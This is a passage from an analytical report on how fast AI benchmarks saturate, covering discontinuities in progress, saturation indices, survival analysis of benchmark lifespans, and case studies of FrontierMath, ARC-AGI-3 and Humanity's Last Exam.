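About a third of the measures had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That share is probably an upper limit, because the researchers mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain one.

The choice of curve can matter even more than it did for AlexNet. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for the accelerating growth of warships.

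*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also describes a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When two pilots made the crossing in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. The steady gains in aircraft speed hadn't shown up in the crossing record until range was sufficient, much as all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains on a benchmark. Someone following both aircraft range and speed could have predicted the jump.

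Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, as happened with ImageNet, though chess in 2008 is a counterexample.

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute.

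GPT-3 and GPT-4o are four years apart, which makes the earlier rate 1.25 points a year. The step to 75.7% would have taken 57 years at that rate but took about seven months, so o3 was 56 years ahead of the trend. Log-odds give a much smaller figure, but they are undefined at exactly 0%, so GPT-3 needs an assumed nonzero score, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If GPT-3's true score was 0.5%, o3 was about 6 years ahead, and if it was 0.1%, o3 was about 3.5 years ahead.

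The long flat stretch also appears only in the scores of general-purpose language models. Programs written for these puzzles won the first public contest in 2020 with about 20%, and the best contest score reached 55.5% in late 2024. At that rate of roughly 8 points a year, o3's 75.7% was only about 2.5 years ahead of the trend. The comparison is imperfect because the contest used different hidden puzzles and strict limits on computing, but o3 did not take the test from unsolvable to solved in one step.

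Sparse measurement and gaps between releases explain only part of the jump. OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, had scored about 20% in September 2024. Including it splits the rise into two steps three months apart, but both are still very steep.

The effect of extra computing is easier to estimate. Using 172 times as much raised o3's log-odds by 0.81, or 0.11 for each of the 7.4 doublings. At that rate, getting from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7% would take about 37 doublings, far more than anyone could pay for. This is only a rough estimate, because the gain per doubling may well be larger at low budgets. Still, it suggests that more computing would not have been enough without the training that taught the model to use it in long chains of reasoning. The effects of training and computing can't be separated cleanly, because GPT-4o had no such training and would have wasted most of the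 extra computing.

Preparation for the test may also have contributed. OpenAI trained the o3 version that ARC Prize tested on 75% of the public practice puzzles. That version, whose score made headlines, was never released to customers. The version released in April 2025 scored roughly 40% to 60%, depending on reasoning effort. Even 40% is about 27 years ahead of the language-model trend in points, so the jump is smaller but still large.

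### Why averages look smoother than their parts

The same systems can show abrupt-looking progress on ARC-AGI-1 while their averages over many tests tend to rise steadily. Grace's 2013 report has an early example from programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a long formula. In competitions, these programs improved by 5–15% a year overall, but the gains on particular problems varied widely. One problem, from a separate collection picked to illustrate fast progress, took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996.

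Averaging can make sudden jumps on individual tests look like a smooth trend. Suppose the score on each of 50 tests stays flat except for a single 40-point jump, which is equally likely to come in any of ten years. Each jump raises the average by only 40/50, or 0.8 points. About five tests jump each year, so the average rises by about 4 points a year and its chart looks like a slightly wobbly line, even though no individual score rose gradually.

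How much the average wobbles depends on whether the tests jump together. If the yearly gain on each of n tests has a standard deviation σ, and the gains on any two tests have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average gain is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the example, σ is 12 points.

| Number of tests | Tests jump independently (ρ = 0) | Tests tend to jump together (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
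| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

Adding tests smooths the average almost without limit if jumps are independent, but with a correlation of only 0.2, the standard deviation never falls below 5.4 points, more than the average yearly gain of 4. A jump therefore still shows in the average when one cause raises many tests at once. If a new training method lifted 20 of the 50 tests by 40 points in a single release, the average would rise by 16 points, or four years of ordinary progress. The choice of tests also matters because an average made up mostly of mathematics tests would jump with any breakthrough in mathematics.

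AI Impacts' data loosely fit this pattern. Its 16 measures of single product features, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Its six measures closer to a product's overall performance averaged 0.3 each, none of them large. Overall performance depends on many features, so a jump in one of them has a smaller effect on the whole. But six measures are too few to prove much, and Grace isn't sure that broader measures are smoother in general.

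She gives a good reason for doubt. Many broad records, such as the highest altitude reached by any means, are maxima rather than averages. If rockets improve steadily from far behind and then overtake everything else, the overall record bends sharply upwards even though no technology jumped. Frontier scores are also maxima, so a new kind of model can improve for years without affecting the frontier, then pass the old kind and raise the frontier much faster.

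A smooth average is thus good evidence that no single change has lifted most tests at once, but very weak evidence about any one ability, so it can't rule out a jump on a particular task. The spread of reasoning models from late 2024 is the best recent candidate for such a change, since scores on AIME problems and ARC-AGI-1 both rose steeply within a few months. But developers applied the method to different kinds of task over many releases, so in a broad index it would appear more as a faster slope than as a single step, like the break in the Epoch Capabilities Index trend in 2024.

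## Measuring how long benchmarks last

If AI improves faster, new benchmarks should saturate sooner, so people often cite short benchmark lifespans as evidence of acceleration. On an Epoch AI podcast in 2026, the host said that most benchmarks were saturating within months and that really good ones might last a year or two, though this was an impression rather than a measurement. Measuring a lifespan requires a rule for when it ends, and the rules in use can give different dates for the same benchmark.

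### When a benchmark counts as finished

Under one common rule, a benchmark lasts until a system matches the human baseline. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018, had a top average score of 70.0 at launch. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured a human average of 87.1, using crowdworkers who had only brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. Nangia and Bowman called this estimate conservative, and a higher one would have made GLUE last longer under this rule.

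The human scores for SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, are even harder to interpret. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), several teams produced them using different methods. One team averaged the scores of individual people, while another took a majority vote among annotators, which tends to cancel out individual mistakes and raise the human score.

Other analysts use a fixed score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%, which is easy to apply but ignores the benchmark's ceiling. No model would legitimately reach 90% on a test with a ceiling of 88%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces MMLU scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts the practical limit near 93%. After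 correcting for that ceiling and for guessing, a score of 90% covers about 96% of the available range.

Estimating the ceiling from the scores is risky, as the AIME example showed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted ceilings of 94% for MMLU and an impossible 104% for the programming test HumanEval. It also fitted a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has since scored higher.

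Under the third rule, a benchmark's life ends when it can no longer separate the best models. MMLU reached that point in about 2024, a year before it would end under the 90% rule. Lee notes that frontier models since then have all scored between 88% and 93%, where the differences could be noise.

Time horizons have no maximum score, but they become less precise as models solve the hardest tasks in the suite. METR, the research group that measures them, estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of those tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit.

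### From more than a decade to about a year

The best-known comparison of lifespans uses the human baseline. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, put several benchmarks on one chart by rescaling every score:

rescaled score = (score − human score) / |first score − human score|

Each benchmark starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a system matches people. GLUE's best score on 24 May 2019 was 83.9. The human score was 87.1, which is 17.1 points above the starting score, so 83.9 becomes (83.9 − 87.1) / 17.1, or −0.19. On the chart, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Switchboard (telephone conversations) took well over a decade to reach 0, and GLUE took about a year. GLUE lasted under a year according to Kiela and colleagues, and a little over a year according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) in *SuperGLUE*.

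Kiela and several co-authors updated the chart in 2023 for the company Contextual AI, in *Plotting Progress in AI*. They reported that models had saturated SuperGLUE even faster than GLUE, but that the curves for the harder tests that followed were slightly less steep. The test conditions had also changed. After GPT-3, researchers began to give models a few examples or none, whereas earlier systems had usually trained on each benchmark's own practice data.

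The rescaling also hides how far scores had to rise. GLUE's rise from 70% to 87.1% is 1.06 in log-odds, while a rise from 10% to 90% is 4.39. At the same pace, a test that started at 10% and ended at 90% would have lasted about four times as long as GLUE. The comparison is rough because GLUE averages several kinds of score, but its high first score and modest human baseline explain much of why it lasted such a short time.

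Reaching zero on the chart also did not mean that models had mastered the skill. Kiela and colleagues describe models that scored over 90% on two older tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The same models did not score above 50% on later rounds of ANLI, which tests the same skill with examples that people wrote to fool models.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure whether a benchmark still separates the top five models, without using human baselines. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnant. In their conference slides, they give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of a benchmark whose stagnation later ended.

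The index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, with its standard error:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count values of 0.7 or more as high saturation. The number m is the effective size of the test, which they set to the square root of the actual number of questions. They did this to keep the largest tests from dominating the results, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand.

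They applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60.

The index depends heavily on the choice of m. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the top model scores 90% and the fifth-ranked model scores 86%. With m = 20, the standard error is 10.3 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With m = 400, the standard error is 2.3 points, R is 1.74 and the index is 0.05.

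In general, using all n questions raises the published index to the power √n. These are Akhtar and colleagues' worked cases with that change.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published index | Index using all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Under 0.001 |
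| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Under 0.001 |

The two versions of the index rank the 60 benchmarks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but they place only 18.3% of them in the same saturation band out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks separate top models least than about how many have saturated, and its figure of "nearly half" depends on a convention.

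The square root makes tests look much noisier than they are. In the 400-question example, a gap would have to be about 20 points to be significant at the 95% level, compared with 4.5 points using all the questions. The 4-point gap falls just short of significance even with all the questions, although its index of 0.05 is in the band for low saturation. Any index above about 0.02 means that the gap fails the 95% test under the chosen value of m.

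Testing both models on the same questions gives a more precise comparison. Suppose the top model correctly answers 24 questions that the fifth gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 8. The gap is still 16 questions, or 4 points, but it is now nearly three standard errors from zero. This calculation needs each model's individual answers, which leaderboards often don't provide.

The index also leaves out the second condition for saturation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the top score as a stand-in for the ceiling. A group of equally good models therefore produces a high index wherever they are on the scale. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are around 79%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the best models is shrinking, which alone would raise the index even on a test with plenty of room left.

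Saturation was only slightly more common among older benchmarks. Of benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. This might suggest that newer benchmarks saturate sooner, because if lifespans had stayed constant and saturation were permanent, saturation should be much more common among the old ones. But the selection rule could also explain the small difference, because it mostly excludes old benchmarks that developers had stopped reporting by 2022, and many of those had probably saturated.

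Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that help a benchmark last. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Hiding the test data made no clear difference either, but only four benchmarks were private, so reclassifying one would change their saturation rate by 25 percentage points. Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors. Tests that experts had written or checked did somewhat better than others of similar age.

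### Different causes of a short life

In the S-curve for a single benchmark, the steepness k is the test's slope α times the frontier's yearly growth in ability g, so the 4.39/k rule becomes

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (α × g)

On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the frontier rose by an average of 0.55 units a year. The table uses a slower rate of 0.352 and a faster one of 0.689. Its slope of 4 is illustrative. The 4.39 is the difference in log-odds between scores of 10% and 90%, so a different starting score would change it.

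| Case | Slope α | Growth g per year | First score | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 0.352 | 10% | 3.1 |
| Faster AI progress | 4 | 0.689 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Tasks closer together in difficulty | 8 | 0.352 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Higher first score | 4 | 0.352 | 50% | 1.6 |
| Faster AI progress and a very low first score | 4 | 0.689 | 1% | 2.5 |

Doubling the speed of progress halves the lifespan, but so does choosing tasks of more similar difficulty or releasing the test when models already score 50%. A lifespan of 1.6 years is therefore not evidence of fast progress unless you know the slope and the first score. Test designers can also hide an acceleration by writing harder questions. In the last row, AI improves almost twice as fast as in the fourth row, yet the benchmark lasts nearly a year longer.

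A benchmark's measured life also depends on the chosen end point. In the starting case, the benchmark lasts 2.2 years if its life ends at a human baseline of 70%, and 3.7 years if its life ends at 95%.

For recent tests, even the date from which to measure their lifespan is uncertain. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether models can rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. One of its developers said on a podcast that models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Measured from release, those tasks lasted no time, though they had seemed hard enough to include when the team wrote them.

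### Benchmarks that are still open

The blog Live in the Future lists launch and saturation dates for six well-known benchmarks and gives a median lifespan of about two years. All six had already saturated, so the list excludes benchmarks that have gone a long time without saturating. This omission is worst for recent launches.

Suppose five benchmarks come out in January 2016 and last 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 years before they saturate. Five more with the same lifespans come out in January 2024. An analyst who counts only saturated benchmarks in July 2026 finds an average lifespan of 3.8 years for the first group. In the second group, only the benchmarks lasting 1 and 2 years have saturated, so the average is 1.5 years. Lifespans appear to have fallen by more than half, even though they are the same in both groups.

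A benchmark that is still useful after 2.5 years has a lifespan of at least 2.5 years. Statisticians call such a lifespan right-censored, which *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) defines as an observed time no longer than the true one. *SATzilla* (2011) describes the same problem with programs that researchers had stopped at a time limit, and recommends treating the time each program had run as a lower bound on the time it needed to finish. Leaving out the unfinished cases makes the average too short, and so does treating them as if they ended when they were last observed.

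The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses these lower bounds to calculate the share of benchmarks that last beyond a given age t. As *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) gives it, the formula is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ)

The product runs over every age up to t at which at least one benchmark saturated. Just before each of those ages, nⱼ benchmarks were still under observation and unsaturated, and dⱼ of them then saturated at that age.

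In an example with eight benchmarks, four saturated at ages 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 years. The other four, now aged 0.5, 1.2, 2.5 and 3.5 years, have not yet saturated.

| Age in years | Still under observation | Saturated at this age | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 51% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 26% |

Each open benchmark counts until its present age and then drops out of the calculation. The estimated share of benchmarks still open first falls below half at 3 years, so the median lifespan is 3 years. The median for the four saturated benchmarks alone is 1.75 years.

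*Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) lists three assumptions of this method: that cases leave observation for reasons unrelated to their prospects, that survival doesn't depend on when a case entered the study, and that events happened on the recorded dates. Benchmarks can break all three. Developers stop reporting a test when its scores get close to the ceiling, which breaks the first assumption because the last recorded score may come just before saturation. The second is false if lifespans are shrinking, so an analyst needs a separate curve for each group of launch years. If a tracker checks a benchmark only once a year, the recorded date may also be wrong, because saturation could have happened at any time in that year.

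A pause in progress is also an unreliable sign that a benchmark is finished. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 progress curves by shape. Of these, 378 levelled off early, which could mean that scores had reached the test's ceiling, that the technology had stalled or that researchers had lost interest. Another 241 stayed flat for a long time and then rose in a burst, so an analyst who had declared those benchmarks finished during the flat stretch would have been wrong.

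### Are lifespans shrinking?

Benchmark lifespans probably did fall, from well over a decade for MNIST and Switchboard to a few years for the main language tests. GLUE, MMLU and GPQA were all standard tests, and each stopped separating top models within about five years. Leaving out long-lived tests could explain the difference only if many comparable benchmarks from the same years were still separating top models.

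There is much less evidence that lifespans have kept falling since 2018. GLUE lasted about a year and MMLU four or five, while Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, estimates that GPQA lasted about two. Three tests with different end points can't establish a trend, and their lifespans don't steadily shorten from older tests to newer ones. Contextual AI's slightly flatter curves are evidence against a continued decline. Akhtar and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 60 benchmarks, but they observed each one at a single moment, so their data don't show how long any of them lasted.

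The cause of the earlier fall is also uncertain. Faster progress probably contributed, but GLUE had a high first score, and many more researchers were competing by then. To test this properly, an analyst would need to choose benchmarks at launch, use the same rule to decide when each one ends, and record its first score and how much its questions vary in difficulty. The analyst could then estimate the growth of ability directly instead of using lifespans as a substitute.

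## How fast the hard benchmarks of 2023 to 2026 fell

The table covers ten benchmarks built since 2023 to be hard for the best models of the time. Models have passed 90% on four of them, each within about two years of its launch, though on ARC-AGI-3 only with the more generous of its two harnesses.

In the months columns, "≤12" means a model had passed the mark within 12 months, perhaps much sooner, and ">13" means none had passed it after 13 months. A dash marks a missing figure.

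| Benchmark and launch | What made it hard | Best score at launch | Latest score in the series | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, November 2023 | Graduate science that is hard to look up | 39%, GPT-4 | 95.45%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (September 2026 table) | ≤12 | ≤24 | Roughly, but testers differ |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 | Faults in real software projects | 33%, GPT-4o | 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | ≤14 | >15 | No, harnesses differ |
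| SWE-bench Pro, September 2025 | Longer and more realistic repairs | 23.3% | 80.3% (mid-2026) | ≤8 | >8 | Doubtful, many tasks are flawed |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, November 2024 | Unpublished problems that take experts hours | Under 2% | 40.3%, GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | >13 | >13 | No, testers differ |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | Research-level mathematics | 6%, o4-mini | 100%, GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | ≤14 | ≤14 | No, Epoch corrected the set |
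| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | Expert questions that earlier models had failed | 8%, o1 | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 with tools (November 2026) | ≤17 | >21 | No, the latest score used tools |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles than ARC-AGI-1 | Under 5% | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | ≤9 | ≤16 | Mostly |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Games without instructions | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard harness: 79%, Claude Fable 5.2. Provider Adapter: 100%, GPT-6.2 (both November 2026) | ≤6 on Standard | >7 on Standard, ≤6 on the Adapter | Only within one harness |
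| OSWorld, April 2024 | Operating ordinary desktop programs | 12% | 61.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | ≤18 | >17 | No, set-ups differ |
| OSWorld 2.0, 2026 | Long computer tasks | – | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | – | Not with version 2.1 |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives the newest ARC-AGI scores for the flagship models of November 2026. It lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. The scores for GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 match the ones they got with the Provider Adapter harness, so GPT-6.2's 100% probably comes from that harness too.

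Developers reported several of the late-2025 figures themselves, and these are collected in Buntz (2025), *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, and Buntz (2025), *Claude Sonnet 4.5 pushes coding SOTA, but its physics intuition still lags*. Newer models have probably scored higher on those tests, but developers tend to switch to new ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, opens with Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is in the table.

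Changing the test set can raise scores a lot by itself. On the original SWE-bench, released in October 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the issues. When OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had checked, GPT-4o scored 33% on it and 16% on the original.

The scoring rule matters just as much on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on version 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. On version 2.1, KultureGeek's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports 81.5% for Google's Carbon and 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, and TecAdmin (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Fable 5.2.

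Those scores include partial credit. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi also gives Fable 5.2 a strict score of 55%, which counts only fully completed tasks. The strict score is more relevant for someone who wants to leave a computer task to the model without checking the result.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When the first problems came out in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Epoch added the 50 research-level problems of Tier 4 in July 2025.

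Epoch kept 48 of those problems private for testing. The best score on launch day was 6.25%, or three problems, according to the Manifold forecasting question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, though other accounts put it at about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set the next record, 13%, in October 2025. It solved six problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had.

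In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Epoch's corrected set, a score of 97.6%. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that gathers results from elsewhere, ranks GPT-6.1 Sol first with 100% in an Epoch run dated 29 September.

Correcting the test explains only a small part of the rise. Epoch corrected 42% of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, GPT-5 Pro's six correct answers would have come from about 28 sound problems, a success rate of 22% instead of 13%. Astra's score is still 76 points higher.

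New tools can't account for much of the rise either, because GPT-5 Pro could already search the web and run code. The effect of using more compute per problem is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's own earlier results may have differed from Epoch's partly because OpenAI used more compute or a more powerful harness. But GPT-5 Pro already used a great deal of compute on each answer. Better training is therefore the most likely main cause, especially since a program can check the answers.

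There is also a conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, which could have helped Astra on those problems. But Astra missed only one Tier 4 problem, so it missed at most one that OpenAI hadn't seen.

Tier 4 thus lasted 14 months, and Tao's estimate for the easier problems looks too long. This is strong evidence that models can now solve hard problems with definite answers. Tier 4 doesn't test two other parts of mathematicians' work, choosing which questions to ask and writing proofs that others can check. Other evidence suggests that the gains extend somewhat beyond the test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem.

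### ARC-AGI-3

The scores on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness stayed close to zero for months and then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

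These percentages compare a model's number of actions with a human baseline, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean Astra finished 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, although people can finish all of them.

Part of the early rise may come from a new prompt. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a change to the default instructions, which now explicitly invite the model to carry information forward between moves. The March scores were obtained with the old instructions, but the change can't explain the rise from 1.5% to 79%.

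Memory also made a large difference. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, as the Provider Adapter does, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

Sol's low Standard score was therefore partly due to forgetting. Astra coped better with the same restriction by writing good notes. ARC Prize says Astra recorded objects, coordinates and plans in its own dense shorthand. So some of the rise in Standard scores comes from better note-taking, which is useful but is a different skill from working out a game's rules.

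Greater spending explains less of the difference in scores. Testing Opus 4.8 on 55 games cost over $10,000. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098, at most 2.6 times as much, and scored about 42 times as high. If that run covered the same 55 games, it cost roughly $475 per game, which is still expensive compared with the $13 or so per game attempted that ARC Prize paid its human testers, before bonuses.

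Training aimed at this type of game could also explain the jump. Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic hasn't said what caused the jump, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the actual games.

The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 also beat Opus 4.8 on Witness, but by a much smaller margin than on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On a puzzle with familiar mechanics, its output described the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way.

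Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Both explanations are plausible with so few games. If Ning is right, part of the jump is specific to this style of puzzle and wouldn't carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar problems.

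On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI might finish a game but would need far more exploration than a person, so action efficiency would keep separating the two. It now thinks that once a frontier model understands a game, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

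The ability is still far from universal. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can do well on static puzzles and still do badly at the games. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules, where the same action always has the same effect. For this reason, ARC Prize says that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

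### Humanity's Last Exam

The paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam said models could plausibly score above 50% on it by the end of 2025. Progress was slower than the designers expected, at least for models working without tools.

The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that the record on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% in January 2025 to 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41% for its Deep Think mode that November. Claude Fable 5 had scored 53% by June 2026 in a run by Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The record therefore rose 33 points in the first ten months and only 12 in the next seven.

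Measured in log-odds, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose about 1.9 units a year as they went from 8% to 53%. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose about 5.6 units a year, roughly three times as fast, and the difference isn't just due to the tests' different starting scores.

One likely reason is that its 2,500 questions cover many specialised subjects, and a method that improves mathematical reasoning won't supply an obscure fact about another field. Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy on a different knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, rises strongly with model size among open models. If knowledge depends on size in the same way here, progress requires larger models, which cost more to train and run. Errors in the answer key may also lower scores.

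Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, 21 points above Fable 5 five months earlier, but only Fable 5.2 had tools. A model with tools can look up a fact it never learned, so the two scores measure different things, and the jump may not mean that progress sped up again. Part of the gain surely comes from a better model, but it's impossible to tell how much from these two scores.

The amount of computing per question doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Fable 5's run cost about $2,200, or less than a dollar a question, compared with hundreds of dollars for each ARC-AGI-3 game Astra played. The score also includes answers from the weaker Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's safety filters stop a request about, for example, biology or chemistry. The exam includes such questions, so the combination may have scored lower than Fable 5 would have alone.

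A high score here shows that a model can answer difficult closed questions in many fields. It is weaker evidence that the model can do expert work, which also requires noticing which questions matter and finding out whether the answers are right.

### Tests that held out longer

Epoch AI recently designed a test called EBR-bench to measure learning from practice. A model repeatedly plays the board game Earthborne Rangers and takes notes between attempts. Epoch AI explains in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* that it chose this game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak spatial reasoning matters little.

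Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that when the benchmark launched, frontier models scored far below expert humans and showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs.

That was in July. A 7 October update, listed on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch has since banned the card, so scores from before and after the ban are not comparable.

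The useful measure of whether Astra can learn from practice is the change in its results from early attempts to late ones. A model that finds the card on its first attempt and wins every game averages 100% but doesn't improve. If it instead loses ten games, discovers the card and then wins twenty, it averages only 67%, although it has clearly learned something. When a loophole brings a perfect score, there is no improvement to measure, so the score doesn't show whether Astra can learn from practice.

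Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark tests models on the card game Slay the Spire and its sequel. Frontier models could barely win a few months before Epoch published its 2026 results, but in those results they won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest. The easiest setting is nearly saturated, but the hardest may take years to reach that point, or perhaps only months.

Scores have also risen more slowly on some tests of long professional work. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild whole programs, the best score was 56% in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), even though Epoch let models work for weeks at a time. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the best Claude score rose only from 6.4% to 7.2% with Fable 5.2, and Astra scored 8.6%. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, Fable 5.2 scored 60%, two points below the best earlier Claude model.

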